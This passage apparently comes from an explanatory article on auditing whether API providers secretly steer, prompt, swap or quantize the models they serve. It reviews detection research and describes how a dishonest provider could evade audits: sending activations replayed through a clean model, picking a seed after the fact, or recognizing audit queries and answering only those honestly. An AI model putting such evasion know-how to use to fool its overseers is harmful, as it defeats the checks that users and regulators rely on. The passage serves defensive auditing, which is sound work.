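These checks can be cheap if they use the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could get these from 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token back, and compared the average log probabilities at different times. On a set of small changes to five models, this method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead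 of $146.

Where a provider returns only text, the auditor can look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. The model divides each token's score by a setting called the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens both score 2 and a small change raises one to 2.05, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only from 50% to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%, so the other token almost never appears.

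*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this effect. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the test scored 0.90, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them.

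Neither team tested steering vectors. Both methods detected very slight fine-tuning. A constant vector acts much like a small change to the weights, so the methods would probably detect that too. But a vector that the provider switches on only for questions about hotels would not affect the answer to "x".

### Why a difference doesn't reveal its cause

Different changes can produce exactly the same shift in a model's output probabilities. In the toy model, the casual and formal scores were (2, 1), which gave a 27% chance of a formal reply. Steering toward formality with a coefficient of 0.5 makes the scores (2, 1.5) and raises the chance to 38%. Setting the temperature to 2 halves the original scores to (1, 0.5), which also gives 38%.

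A second question can separate these two explanations. If its scores are (1, 2), a formal reply starts at a probability of 73%. The vector raises this to 82%, while the higher temperature lowers it to 62%. A hidden system prompt is much harder to distinguish from a vector because both shift the log odds of a behavior, as Bigelow and colleagues found.

A test on current models shows how easily harmless changes cause false alarms. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colors. Models favor different options, so their choices help identify them. With five questions asked 50 times each, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they studied most closely.

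Miao and colleagues then kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, use lowercase or reply in a structured format, the test accepted it as unchanged in at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. They acknowledge that a test based only on answers can't determine what caused a difference.

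The opposite approach is to look for answers that hardly change with the prompt. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*KBF*, 2026) ask about obscure facts for which a model keeps giving the same number, even if it is wrong. Across six combinations of prompts and settings, their test caught all 60 substituted models and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the correct model. The test could miss steering entirely, because it is designed to identify the model whatever else changes.

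An auditor could narrow down the cause by using both kinds of test. If the answers about obscure facts match the reference but the favorite letters and numbers don't, the provider is probably running the advertised model with different instructions, settings or activations. The auditor would still need other evidence to tell these three possibilities apart, and strong steering might also disturb the recall of facts.

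### Fingerprints of system prompts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested whether an auditor can recognize the effect of a particular system prompt. Their work was meant for developers who suspect a competitor of running a stolen prompt. They collected 288,000 answers from four families of models on eight kinds of task.

Their method converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages three answers per question. For each question it then computes

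gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

The "unrelated" answers come from a prompt in the same field that sets a different task. A positive gap means the suspect resembles the original more than the unrelated prompt does.

Excluding one task with faulty data, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers on average. The share ranged from 1.7% on general-knowledge questions to 42.9% on school mathematics, where prompts can influence how the model sets out its reasoning. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, detection averaged 0.876 when the original and the suspect ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. Detection did no better than chance in 11 of 128 combinations, five of them on the task with faulty data.

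The researchers report that they can identify a copied prompt more than 99.9% of the time by asking 25 questions and declaring a match when most of the gaps are positive. But this rule could also lead to many false accusations. If an innocent prompt is equally likely to give a positive or a negative gap on each question, the rule will declare a match half the time. Requiring at least 18 positive gaps would lower false alarms to about 2% and still catch about 85% of copies, assuming the questions are independent.

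Rewording a stolen prompt barely lowered detection, but adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered it from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers. A steering vector for tone might hide a prompt's fingerprint in the same way.

An auditor could adapt this method to steering by building a vector for a suspected purpose, such as favoring a hotel chain, adding it to a clean copy of the model, and checking whether the served model's answers resemble the copy's. This test wouldn't find a vector whose purpose nobody had guessed, and it might not distinguish a vector from a prompt with the same purpose.

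### Internal states that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* seems to offer a cleaner way to tell a vector from a prompt. The number of possible prompts is finite for any context window, so prompts can produce only a finite number of exact internal states. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce.

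An auditor who sees only the model's words can't use the proof to detect steering, because the proof concerns exact activations. A steered activation and a prompted one can differ in every coordinate and still make the same next word most likely.

### Checking the computation itself

An auditor with access to the model's activations can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the activations. If the provider added a vector αv at one layer, the activations match before that layer and differ by αv at that layer for every steered token. An undisclosed system prompt would produce differences that vary from token to token, so the comparison can distinguish it from steering.

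Even honest runs don't match exactly, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. The auditor must therefore first measure how much honest runs vary. *DiFR* also compresses the activations so the provider has less to send. This method detected a coarsely quantized model almost perfectly from two tokens of output.

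A dishonest provider could defeat this check by generating the answer with steering on, running the finished text through the clean model, and sending the auditor the activations from that second run. These would match perfectly, because the clean model computes the same activations for a text whether or not it generated that text.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method closes this gap by checking which tokens were chosen. A model usually picks its next token at random according to the probabilities. Many systems do this by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, which determines the random numbers, they should nearly always choose the same token.

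In the toy model at a temperature of 1, suppose the seed gives 0.2 for the casual reply and 0.4 for the formal one. The clean totals are 2.2 and 1.4, so the model should reply casually. A vector that adds 3 to the formal score changes the totals to 2.2 and 4.4, and the model replies formally. In the auditor's clean run, the formal reply loses by 0.8. Rounding could explain a tiny gap but not one this large.

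In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to detect coarse quantization almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different types of GPU, so very weak steering might also go undetected. The auditor needs the weights and the full context, including any hidden system prompt. The two sides also have to fix the seed before the model answers, or the provider could search for one that fits the steered text.

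Reviewing the serving code also helps, because it can reveal where the software is able to change activations and which requests trigger this. But the provider might show the auditor one program and run another. Hardware attestation addresses this problem by having a protected area of the processor produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded into it, which outsiders can compare with the approved versions. On a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that this protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one.

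A provider could run the exact approved weights and still steer the model, so the signed record would have to cover the weights, the serving software, the file that holds the steering vector and any way of overriding that vector for a single request. Attestation also requires the provider's cooperation and trust in the hardware's manufacturer.

Zero-knowledge proofs would give a mathematical guarantee without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days.

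### Closed models and audits that providers recognize

Comparing a model with a clean copy is realistic mainly for open models. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, the tests by Miao and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues use the developer's own service as the reference. They can catch a reseller that substitutes or alters the model, but not a developer that steers every copy it serves, because the reference is then steered too.

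Outsiders can still compare a model's responses across dates, across accounts, or between the developer's app and its API. They can also ask the model itself, though its answer means little unless someone has trained it to report steering, as in *Steering Awareness*. Without systematic checks, even a large change can go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues point to a series of faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

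A provider could also recognize an audit and turn the steering off. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could match incoming questions against known tests and use the genuine model only for those that match. A provider would easily spot an auditor asking for a random letter 50 times in a row. Fang and colleagues therefore use questions that resemble ordinary requests and that auditors can easily replace with new ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also avoids recognizable patterns in its queries, but its method needs a genuine copy of the model.

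Neither precaution helps if the provider recognizes auditors by their accounts instead of their questions. Auditors could get around this by asking ordinary users to donate their conversations, since the provider would have had no sign of an audit when it answered those users. For an open model, auditors could then put the same questions to a clean copy and compare the answers.
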